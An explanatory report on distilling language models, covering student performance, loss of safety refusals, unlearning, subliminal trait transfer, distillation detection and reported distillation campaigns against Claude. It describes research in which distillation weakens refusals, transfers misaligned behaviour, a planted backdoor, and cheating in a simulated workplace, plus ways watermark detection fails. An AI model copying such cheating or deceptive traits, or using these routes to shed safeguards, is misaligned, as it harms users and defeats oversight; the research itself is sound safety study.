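*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much a small model can gain from distillation. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, was fine-tuned on worked solutions from three commercial models. The students were tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. For comparison, another student was trained only on questions and final answers. The scores are averages over three runs.

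| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the school problems, the worked solutions accounted for nearly all the gain. On the competition problems, the best student was only five points ahead of the one trained on final answers, and the student trained on Gemini's solutions was less than one point ahead. The starting score of 0.76% probably understates the original model's ability, because a model without instruction training often doesn't format its answers the way a marking program expects. The comparison also has no scores for the teachers, so it doesn't show how far below them the students remained.

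A second experiment measured the remaining gap directly. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) distilled a model with fewer than 1 billion weights to summarise and classify text, and reported each result as

gap closed = (student − starting model) / (teacher − starting model)

If a student model starts at 40 and reaches 70, and its teacher scores 80, the student has closed 75% of the gap. On summaries, the student in the study closed 92% of the gap in length but only 12% in faithfulness, which is whether a summary sticks to its source. Results on classification were more mixed. The student passed its teacher on the urgency of a text, but the study attributes this to a skewed set of reference answers. The percentage also becomes unstable when the teacher is barely better than the starting model, so the study reports the plain differences as well.

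Larger students come closer to matching their teachers. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained students of 12 sizes, from 0.1 million to 11.5 million weights, to imitate a model of about 0.68 million weights that had help from an outside program on puzzles and bracket-matching. The gap between student and teacher shrank as student size increased, and it disappeared once the students were large enough. These models are thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot and their tasks are artificial, but the result suggests that a student's shortfall comes partly from its size, not only from distillation.

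A stronger teacher also seems to help even when it is much larger than the student. Some researchers had worried that a small model would learn better from a modest teacher whose reasoning it could follow. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found signs of this in some set-ups, but the effect was outweighed when one teacher was far better than the other. On some tasks, though, at least one student performed worse after distillation than before.

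In an April 2026 memo quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that models from covert distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The summarising student fits that description because it nearly matched its teacher on one measure and stayed close to its starting point on another. But the students here with published scores have at most about 3 billion weights, and a company with more hardware can train a much larger one.

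It is also hard to tell how much distillation contributed to a company's models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company's models.

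A student can be hazardous enough to blocklist without matching P. Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 on help with a harmful task, P scores 90, and hosts refuse any model that scores 60 or more. A student that starts at 30 reaches the limit by closing half the gap between its score and P's. If it closed 12% of the gap it would score about 37, and if it closed 92% it would score about 85. A student that starts at 50 needs to close only a quarter of the gap. The memo's claim can therefore be true of a student that still belongs on a list of models with dangerous capabilities.

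### Dangerous abilities and safeguards

Anthropic claimed in its September 2026 report that a model distilled from a leading model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company reasoned that general reasoning contributes to nearly every task, so a student model that reasons better also becomes more useful for dangerous work.

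The explanation is plausible, because a student that starts from an open model has already been trained on a great deal of biology and computer code, and better reasoning could help it use that material. But Anthropic hasn't published the research, and its report doesn't describe the student, the tests, the scores or how much of the dangerous ability the student had before distillation. Anthropic also has interests at stake. It sells access to the models that others distil, its terms restrict using them to train competitors, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. Published results on mathematics support its claim that reasoning skill can pass to a student, but they don't measure whether that skill then carries over to weapons.

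Anthropic also reported that safeguards do not transfer. In February it had written more cautiously that students were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Part of the claim follows from how companies protect closed models. Some protections, such as filters that block requests and staff who close suspicious accounts, operate outside the model, so imitating the model would not reproduce them. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. A student could learn these from examples, but a set of answers to maths and programming questions contains few refusals to imitate.

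Independent research mostly supports this. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training students on a teacher's safe refusals left them less safe.

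*DART* (2026) reached a similar result while trying to make models better at judging when groups of people should be treated differently. Distillation improved the student's reasoning, but the teacher's safety properties "did not transfer automatically". After a later repair stage, the finished model was more accurate than the starting one (69% against 39%) and less toxic. The paper hypothesizes that distillation may pass on explicit task knowledge but lose constraints that the teacher's answers never state.

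Distillation can weaken some protective behaviours and strengthen others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model that had learned reasoning from a teacher model with the ordinary instruction-tuned version. On harmless prompts, the distilled model produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). On one test that pushed the models to reveal private information, the distilled model did so about half as often (49.7% of cases against 96.5%).

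Developers can also transfer safeguards on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything, and its students learned the safety behaviour without copying the teacher's refusals of the 805 harmless requests in a standard test. The result still depends on the teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that some larger and more capable teachers were worse at making certain students safe. A developer that wants a safe student therefore has to train and test for safety separately, which somebody distilling P for its dangerous abilities would have no reason to do.

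### Suppressed knowledge

A student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, which may not show everything the teacher can do. Developers sometimes use unlearning, extra training meant to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. The usual methods mostly hide the ability, and a little more training can bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student would inherit an ability hidden in its teacher.

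In one experiment, researchers trained a small model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a second model, the oracle, only on the English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle, so a test of their outputs would have found no difference.

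Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean. The knowledge had survived in the first student's weights even though its behaviour gave no sign of it. The result was the same when the hidden ability was multiplication and division and the permitted ability was addition and subtraction.

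An oracle is rarely available, because it requires knowing in advance which text to leave out. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with teachers produced by three standard unlearning methods. In each case, a randomly initialised student of the suppressed model relearned the forbidden ability more slowly than the suppressed model did. The gain in resistance was smaller when the unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, one method left its model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method, and the first model's student was less resistant to relearning.

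Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(suppressed) + α × β × N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the model starts again from random numbers. More damage made the ability harder to recover but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing.

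Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a real model with about 2 billion weights. They used the biology and cyber sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything directly usable. UNDO made both kinds of knowledge harder to recover, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

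In the Gemma test, α was 0.25 and β was 0, so the damage multiplied every weight by 0.75. The damaged weights still had a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, and later repair would have to change them a lot to hide the connection. A lineage blocklist that included the original would therefore also cover the repaired model, even though dangerous knowledge is harder to recover from it. The list would not cover a student trained from random weights on the suppressed model's outputs, and that student would also be safer.

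These results are compatible with Anthropic's claim because the two involve different kinds of students. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the students that resisted relearning started from random weights or a damaged copy of a suppressed model, and their teachers' outputs showed little or no sign of the forbidden ability. Anthropic is worried about students that are already capable and have whatever knowledge of biology or code they gained in earlier training. Their teachers' outputs also openly contain strong reasoning. Suppressing an ability in P would do little to limit a student whose knowledge came from elsewhere.

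### Hidden traits

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits that don't appear in its teacher's answers, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the same underlying model on them, and the student developed a preference for owls. The same procedure passed on misaligned behaviour, which is harmful or deceptive conduct the developer didn't intend. The traits did not transfer when teacher and student had started from different weights.

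The proposed explanation is that the owl-loving teacher's weights differ slightly from the original model's, which subtly changes the numbers it picks. A student that starts from the same original weights can match those numbers most directly by changing in the same direction, which also moves it towards owls. If the student starts from other weights, it can match the numbers through changes unrelated to owls. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, showed something similar with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A student trained on the teacher's responses to random noise learned to recognise digits, provided the two had started from the same weights. When the researchers gradually varied the starting weights, the student's accuracy rose and fell with the similarity between the two networks' activations, with a correlation of 0.98.

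Later work found that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical gain among those students.

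| How teacher and student compare | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

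In all six rows, students beat every control far more often than chance would explain. Most effects across different models were small, though one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. Most of these tests used models with only 160 million weights.

Experiments on larger models disagree about whether the traits pass between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under instructions to love cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 57–80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. Its Qwen student named dogs in 5.2% of answers after training on numbers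 from a dog-loving OLMo teacher, down from 10.1% before. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models. However, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) passed a trait from a Pythia teacher to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a separately trained model that shared only its tokenizer. It attributes the transfer to similarities in how separately trained models represent the same tokens. Other researchers have passed traits between families through ordinary prose, which can carry far more meaning than numbers.

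Even within one model family, the effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same background instructions as in training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

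Subliminal learning is therefore strongest between models that a provenance test might already connect. If P and a student both started as copies of the same open model, their weights may still look alike, whether or not the student ever trained on P's outputs. A host that found a match could wrongly conclude that the student descended from P, when both descended from the open model. A student from another model family is less likely to pick up hidden traits from P, and its weights don't resemble P's.

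The method can pass on some skills as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used it to improve a student's letter counting, teach it to predict the outputs of a randomly built network, and make it more likely to cheat in a simulated workplace. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that students of a teacher trained on benchmark questions improved on GPQA, a difficult science test, even when they saw only the teacher's number sequences. These results give some support to Anthropic's claim that an ability can pass through unrelated material. But *Beyond Owls* reports that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up, and a company distilling a closed model usually builds its student from a different model. Such a company seems more likely to gain dangerous abilities through ordinary transfer of reasoning than through hidden signals.

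The form of distillation also affects which hidden behaviours survive. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* planted a backdoor in a teacher model that made it refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared in a prompt. The backdoor passed weakly to students trained on the teacher's text and much more strongly to those trained on its output probabilities. An outsider with only a closed model's written answers would therefore be less likely to copy a backdoor than someone who had downloaded the weights and could train on the probabilities.

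## Evidence that a model was distilled from another

A student model inherits none of its teacher's weights, so provenance tests will normally miss the connection. Evidence of distillation has to come from traces of the teacher in the student's behavior or traces of the student's developer in the teacher's logs.

### Choosing among possible teachers

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying which model on a list of candidates a student was distilled from. The tester needs the student's weights and must be able to send inputs to every candidate and read the outputs. The method doesn't require the candidates' weights, the training data, or knowledge of how the developer carried out the distillation.

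For models that sort pictures into categories, it works like this:

1. The tester trains a separate network to generate pictures that the student classifies confidently. The student's file also records the typical average and spread of its activations during training, and the generator learns to produce pictures that reproduce them. These artificial pictures stand in for the training data.
2. The student and every candidate classify the pictures. For each picture, the tester calculates the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the candidate's, the same measure that developers use as a loss in distillation.
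3. The tester turns the divergences into one score per candidate and chooses the highest.

With N pictures, the score for candidate k is

S(k) = (1/N) × [ 1/(D₁ + ε) + … + 1/(D_N + ε) ]

where D₁ to D_N are the divergences and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Taking the inverse makes near-perfect agreement count heavily. If a candidate's divergences on two pictures are 0.1 and 0.4, its score is about (10 + 2.5)/2, or 6.25. A candidate with 0.2 on both pictures scores only 5, although its average divergence is lower.

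Shi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained four teachers with different architectures and distilled each into four students, using three distillation methods. With 100 artificial images, the method identified the right teacher 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, it picked the right teacher from three candidates 75% of the time. On ten public models that generate images from text, it found the right teacher every time with 50 images. This is partly because the tester gives these models an empty prompt, and their distillation had also used empty prompts.

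The method always names one of the candidates. If the true teacher is missing from the list, it returns the most similar candidate, so a host that ran it on every upload would link every upload to some listed model. Shi and colleagues also tried a version that answers yes or no to whether a given student was distilled from a given teacher. On 30 pairs of image generators, 10 of which were true teacher-student pairs, it was right 86% of the time with 50 images and 80% with 100. Always answering no would have been right 67% of the time.

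The teacher's influence also has to be strong. A developer can train a student partly on correct labels and partly on the teacher's outputs. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, the student could resemble an unrelated model of the same architecture as much as it resembled its teacher. Shi and colleagues did not test language models but name that as a next step.

### Patterns in which experts a model uses

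Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many smaller networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the router picks 8 of 256 experts. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, propose that distillation passes on part of a teacher's pattern of expert use, even when the student learns only from text.

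Their test measures two things in a model's last expert layer. Specialisation is how often the router picks each expert for each subject, such as mathematics or code. Collaboration is how often it picks two particular experts together. Because the numbering of experts is arbitrary, the test first lines up the two models' experts in the way that makes their patterns most alike. It then measures the remaining difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. The final score is

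score = −½ × (specialisation distance + collaboration distance)

so a higher score means more similar patterns.

Outsiders can't see which experts a closed teacher model uses, and some models have no experts at all. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune an open mixture-of-experts model on the teacher's answers to 280 prompts, as a stand-in for the teacher, and examine that model's experts.

Li and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as a closed teacher and used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as the student. On each of nine datasets covering code, mathematics, science and riddles, they trained one copy with DeepSeek-R1's outputs and one without, then used the test to identify which copy was the student. With access to the students' own experts, the test was right on eight of the nine pairs. They report this as 94% because they average over the four subjects, and the only error was in code, which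 had four pairs. When they used stand-ins for the students as well, the test was right on all nine.

Nine pairs are too few to rank the methods. A competing method that had learned the writing styles of different models was right on seven, one or two fewer than the expert method. Trying to get the models to reveal their teacher's identity failed on every pair.

The test was also easier than a host's task, because each pair contained exactly one student. A host receives a single upload, with no comparison model trained the same way but without the teacher, and the study sets no threshold for judging one model alone. DeepSeek-R1 was the only teacher tested, so the results don't show whether the method could tell DeepSeek-R1's students from those of other reasoning models.

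### Using an earlier version as the baseline

A host could find it easier to obtain an older version of the same model than a twin. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a test for language models that draws on membership inference, a family of methods for checking whether a model trained on a particular text. Models usually predict their training text better than other text, so a student should predict its teacher's answers unusually well.

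That comparison is unreliable by itself, because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore measure how much better the student predicts the text than its earlier version does:

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

Here ℓ is the same loss that developers use to train a student on text, calculated on a candidate teacher's answer. In an invented example, the earlier version has a loss of 0.90 on teacher A's answers and the student has 0.60, so A scores 0.30. On teacher B's answers the losses are 0.55 and 0.50, so B scores 0.05. The test identifies A as the teacher because the student improved six times as much on A's answers, even though it predicts B's answers more accurately.

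The tester needs the written answers of each candidate teacher and the student's token probabilities, which a hub can calculate from the uploaded file. The test prompts don't have to match the ones the developer used to train the student. In the main experiment, Rawat and colleagues trained students on one set of mathematical prompts and tested them with another.

They used the test for two tasks. The first was to name the teacher when it was certain to be among the candidates. The second was to decide whether any candidate had taught the student, which requires a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. They removed the true teacher from the list in half the cases for the second task, so guessing would be right about half the time.

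| Task | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name the teacher among 4 candidates | 19 students made for the study | All 19 |
| Name the teacher among 10 candidates | 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | All 7 |
| Was any candidate the teacher? Threshold set on other students of the same teachers | The 19 students, 76 cases | 63 (83%) |
| Was any candidate the teacher? Threshold set on other teachers | The 19 students, 76 cases | 46 (61%) |
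| Was any candidate the teacher? Threshold set on the other 6 public students | The 7 public students, 28 cases | 26 (93%) |

The test identified the right teacher after a student had trained on as few as 32 of the teacher's answers. It was much worse at deciding whether distillation had happened at all, especially with an unfamiliar teacher. The size of the lead depends heavily on the teacher. Under a stricter rule that required a significant lead on two sets of prompts, Rawat and colleagues detected all 12 students of two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning. A host that set its threshold using one hazardous model could therefore get poor results for another.

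The test never identified the right teacher when the testers had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning before them. Accuracy fell to 50% when the teacher had been told to follow a specialised format, and rose to 75% after the testers added examples of the student's own writing to the prompts.

Rawat and colleagues then tried the test on models whose training is in dispute. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in between. With the preview as the earlier version, the test ranked DeepSeek-R1 first by a wide margin among possible teachers of QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. DeepSeek-R1 also showed a preference for the unusual characters that often appear in o1's text, a sign they had found in all four students they trained on o1's answers.

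The researchers call these results preliminary, and there are good reasons for caution. The disputed cases have no known answer to check against, and three ordinary models from Google also showed the character cue, though more weakly. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

A suitable earlier version doesn't always exist. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the researchers had to use GPT-2 XL, a far older model, and they describe the outcome as highly uncertain. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) replace the earlier version with shadow models that the tester trains. Some of these learn from the teacher's reasoning and others only from reference answers, so the tester can see what score to expect in each case. In a preliminary study with one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspects built from Llama-3.2-3B, the test caught every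 student at a false-positive rate of 2%. That rate would still produce many false alarms on a large hub.

### Watermarks in the teacher's text

The developer of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking the model's output before anyone trains on it. When a language model writes, a program normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A watermark replaces the random numbers used for this choice with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. The text still reads normally, but somebody with the key can check whether the tokens match those numbers more often than expected by chance.

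In one simple watermarking scheme, the key marks half of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model is more likely to choose those tokens. Ordinary text uses favoured tokens about half the time, so 10,000 tokens of it should include about 5,000 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. A text with 5,200 is four standard deviations above the expected number, and an excess at least that large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

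In 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that students trained on watermarked answers also produce too many favoured tokens. They called the effect radioactivity, a term from 2020 work on images in which researchers could detect when a model had trained on marked pictures, even if these made up only 1% of the data. The 2024 test examines only the suspect model's text, counting favoured tokens where the preceding words also occur in the teacher's watermarked text, since a student is unlikely to follow the key elsewhere.

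Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study by researchers at Meta, found that this count often fails because the same sequences of words don't recur often enough. They propose a test that looks for the key's effect across whole answers:

1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to a set of prompts. On different prompts from the same subject, the tester collects the teacher's answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that the developer never used in its service.
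2. A small, unrelated model called the probe processes each answer. The tester calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that answer more likely, and averages the gradients for the suspect and for each key.
3. The tester removes the parts of the gradients that ordinary models share, which mostly reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
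4. The tester calculates the cosine similarity between what is left for the suspect and what is left for each key, then ranks the keys.

The false-alarm probability follows directly from the ranking:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

If the real key scores higher than all 999 decoys, p is 1/1,000. If four decoys score at least as high as the real key, p is 5/1,000. On an unrelated model, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to score highest, so the calculation needs no assumptions about how such models usually score.

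Chang and colleagues distilled a watermarked 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 into students with 24 architectures. They made 1,200 students for each watermark setting and trained each student on 1,900 worked mathematical solutions. The table gives the share of students that each test detected when it allowed one false alarm per 1,000 unrelated models. Detection gets harder as the watermark key depends on more of the preceding tokens, because exact repeats become rarer.

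| Preceding tokens the key depends on | New test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so they would also be poor substitutes for their teacher. One exception was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. It solved 87% of school-level problems after distillation in the hardest setting, but the test detected only 24% of its copies. The older test did better on a few weak students, such as those built from Google's Gemma-2-2B.

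The tester also has to ask about the right subject. Chang and colleagues tested 100 student models in the hardest setting, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The test detected 83 of them when the prompts came from the same collection of mathematics problems as their training data, 38 with competition problems, 10 with school problems, 4 with programming tasks and 1 with general chat. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't distilled. If somebody had distilled a teacher on biology, a test with mathematics prompts would probably miss it.

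Diluting the training data had a similar effect. The test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the examples carried the watermark, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when at least three-quarters did. Slightly compressing a student or applying reinforcement learning to it made little difference. Some further training on unmarked text hid the signal from the output-only test, but a different test that used the student's weights and the original training examples could still find it.

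### Watermarks in commercial models

Text watermarks have recently moved from research into commercial use. According to Anthropic, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 watermark their text wherever in the world customers use them. Anthropic is also adding watermarks to older models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the company is complying with EU rules on labelling AI-generated content. Other major developers have signed the same code of practice as Anthropic and will add their own watermarks, according to Anthropic.

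These watermarks are meant to label text, and whether they would also reveal a student depends on the scheme and on how much marked text the student trained on. The new test requires answers under the real key and many decoys, so the teacher's developer normally has to take part. A host would therefore depend on a company with a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's detection tool, which checks text, is in a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators and the media. The watermark also contains no information about the customer, so it can't show which account collected the text.

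The program that picks a model's tokens adds this kind of watermark. If a hazardous model P has open weights, whoever runs a downloaded copy chooses that program, so students of P would carry a usable watermark only if that person had left one switched on.

### Several teachers, chains of students and web text

Most of these experiments gave each student one known teacher, but real training data can come from several models. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a public programming model, was trained on problems written by OpenAI's o3-mini and solutions from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model. A test that has to name one teacher can't describe that history correctly. Rawat and colleagues also don't know which model their test would name if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them before training.

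A distilled model can itself be used to train another. If model A learned from P and model B learned from A, B's answers may resemble P's even though B's developer never used P. A test might identify P as B's teacher if P were the only candidate listed, but A if both were. Somebody would have to decide whether a blocklist of P's students includes B. This problem already arises with the disputed models. Rawat and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview at the top of the ranking for GPT-OSS, but their results suggest that both may have learned from o1, which comes from the same developer as GPT-OSS.

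A developer that trains on web pages can also acquire a teacher's text by accident, without ever prompting the teacher, because the web contains a great deal of model output. Watermarks don't settle whether a developer took the text deliberately. Axios points out that using Claude to tidy up or translate a press release may add Claude's watermark to it, and the release can then end up in another company's training data. The dilution result offers some protection against false accusations, because a small share of watermarked text left no detectable signal in Chang and colleagues' student models. They tested this on sets of 1,900 examples, though, and a model that trains on trillions of tokens may behave differently.

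Anthropic alleged in a September 2026 report that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, another developer could have bought answers from Moonshot's Kimi model, trained on them, and unknowingly produced a student of Claude. A behavioural test that pointed to Claude would correctly identify the source of the training text but mislead investigators about what the developer had done.

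### What Anthropic found in its logs

A company that runs a closed model can see who sends it requests, when, and what they ask. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published its first large report of suspected distillation, which described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Additional grounds for the attribution |
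|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and alternative answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

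For all three, Anthropic also relied on internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their services. It released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and it says nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also upgrade quickly, so this is stronger evidence when combined with the metadata.

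The September report describes much larger campaigns. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times February's total for all three companies.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Reasoning about software engineering, operating-system code and long tasks for agents |
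| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaned reasoning data, grades and training tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Claude's responses to its customers' conversations and coding sessions |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Transcripts bought from companies that resell access to Claude |
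| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Probably transcripts from a reselling service that it had set up |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. These totals are far larger than the training sets in the experiments. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report were about 79 times the 1,900 examples that were enough for Chang and colleagues to detect many student models.

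The Zhipu case bears most directly on hazardous models. Most of the campaigns sought general reasoning and programming skills, but Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from leading American models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Zhipu reportedly built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, collected solutions from another American company's AI, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. It had first tried Claude Fable but gave up after that model's cyber safeguards made the data worse. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public.

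Anthropic's commercial interests are a reason for caution about both reports. In the September report, Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions but gives more detail about what the accounts did than about how it connected them to each company. Outsiders can't inspect the logs. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation campaigns against their models, which makes it more believable that such campaigns happen but doesn't confirm any particular figure.

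### The joint advisory and the companies' replies

On 8 September 2026, a joint government advisory, AA26-251A, named six companies. This official accusation is additional evidence if the agencies had their own sources, such as intelligence or records from several developers, but not if they relied on the same logs as Anthropic's report.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations. Moonshot attributed the gains of its Kimi K3 model to its architecture. Both this and Anthropic's account could be true, because a developer can improve its architecture and its training data at the same time. Anthropic doesn't say which versions of Kimi it believes trained on Claude's answers, so its report doesn't directly contradict Moonshot on K3. The clearest way to separate the two causes would be to retrain K3's architecture without the disputed data and compare the results. Only Moonshot has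 everything needed to do that.

A stronger reply would dispute the traffic evidence, for instance by showing that the accounts belonged to somebody else. This is possible in principle because one reseller can carry requests from many customers. Anthropic reports that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### From a company's queries to a particular model

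A provider's logs can show that somebody collected a model's answers, but not that they trained another model on them, because the training happens on other computers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but its report doesn't give the evidence connecting the exchanges to those three models. The report names no versions for Moonshot or DeepSeek. A host can't block any Moonshot model trained on Claude's answers until somebody identifies its files.

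The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many became training examples. Some were answers to Moonshot's customers, and Moonshot saved at least some of those answers. In one ten-day period, most of Zhipu's requests were for Claude to clean up data that Zhipu already had. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which may have improved its models without making them students in the usual sense.

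Companies can also acquire a teacher model's answers without appearing in its developer's logs. SenseTime's purchased transcripts came from people who had used Claude through other services, so Anthropic's logs would show those services' requests but not SenseTime's training. Research papers sometimes supply the missing evidence. For example, researchers on the Shanghai project that Reuters found in its document review described training on o1's answers. Such an admission identifies both the teacher and the student, which Anthropic's logs can't do by themselves. But researchers have to choose to publish it, and a developer that expects a host to ban its model has little reason to.

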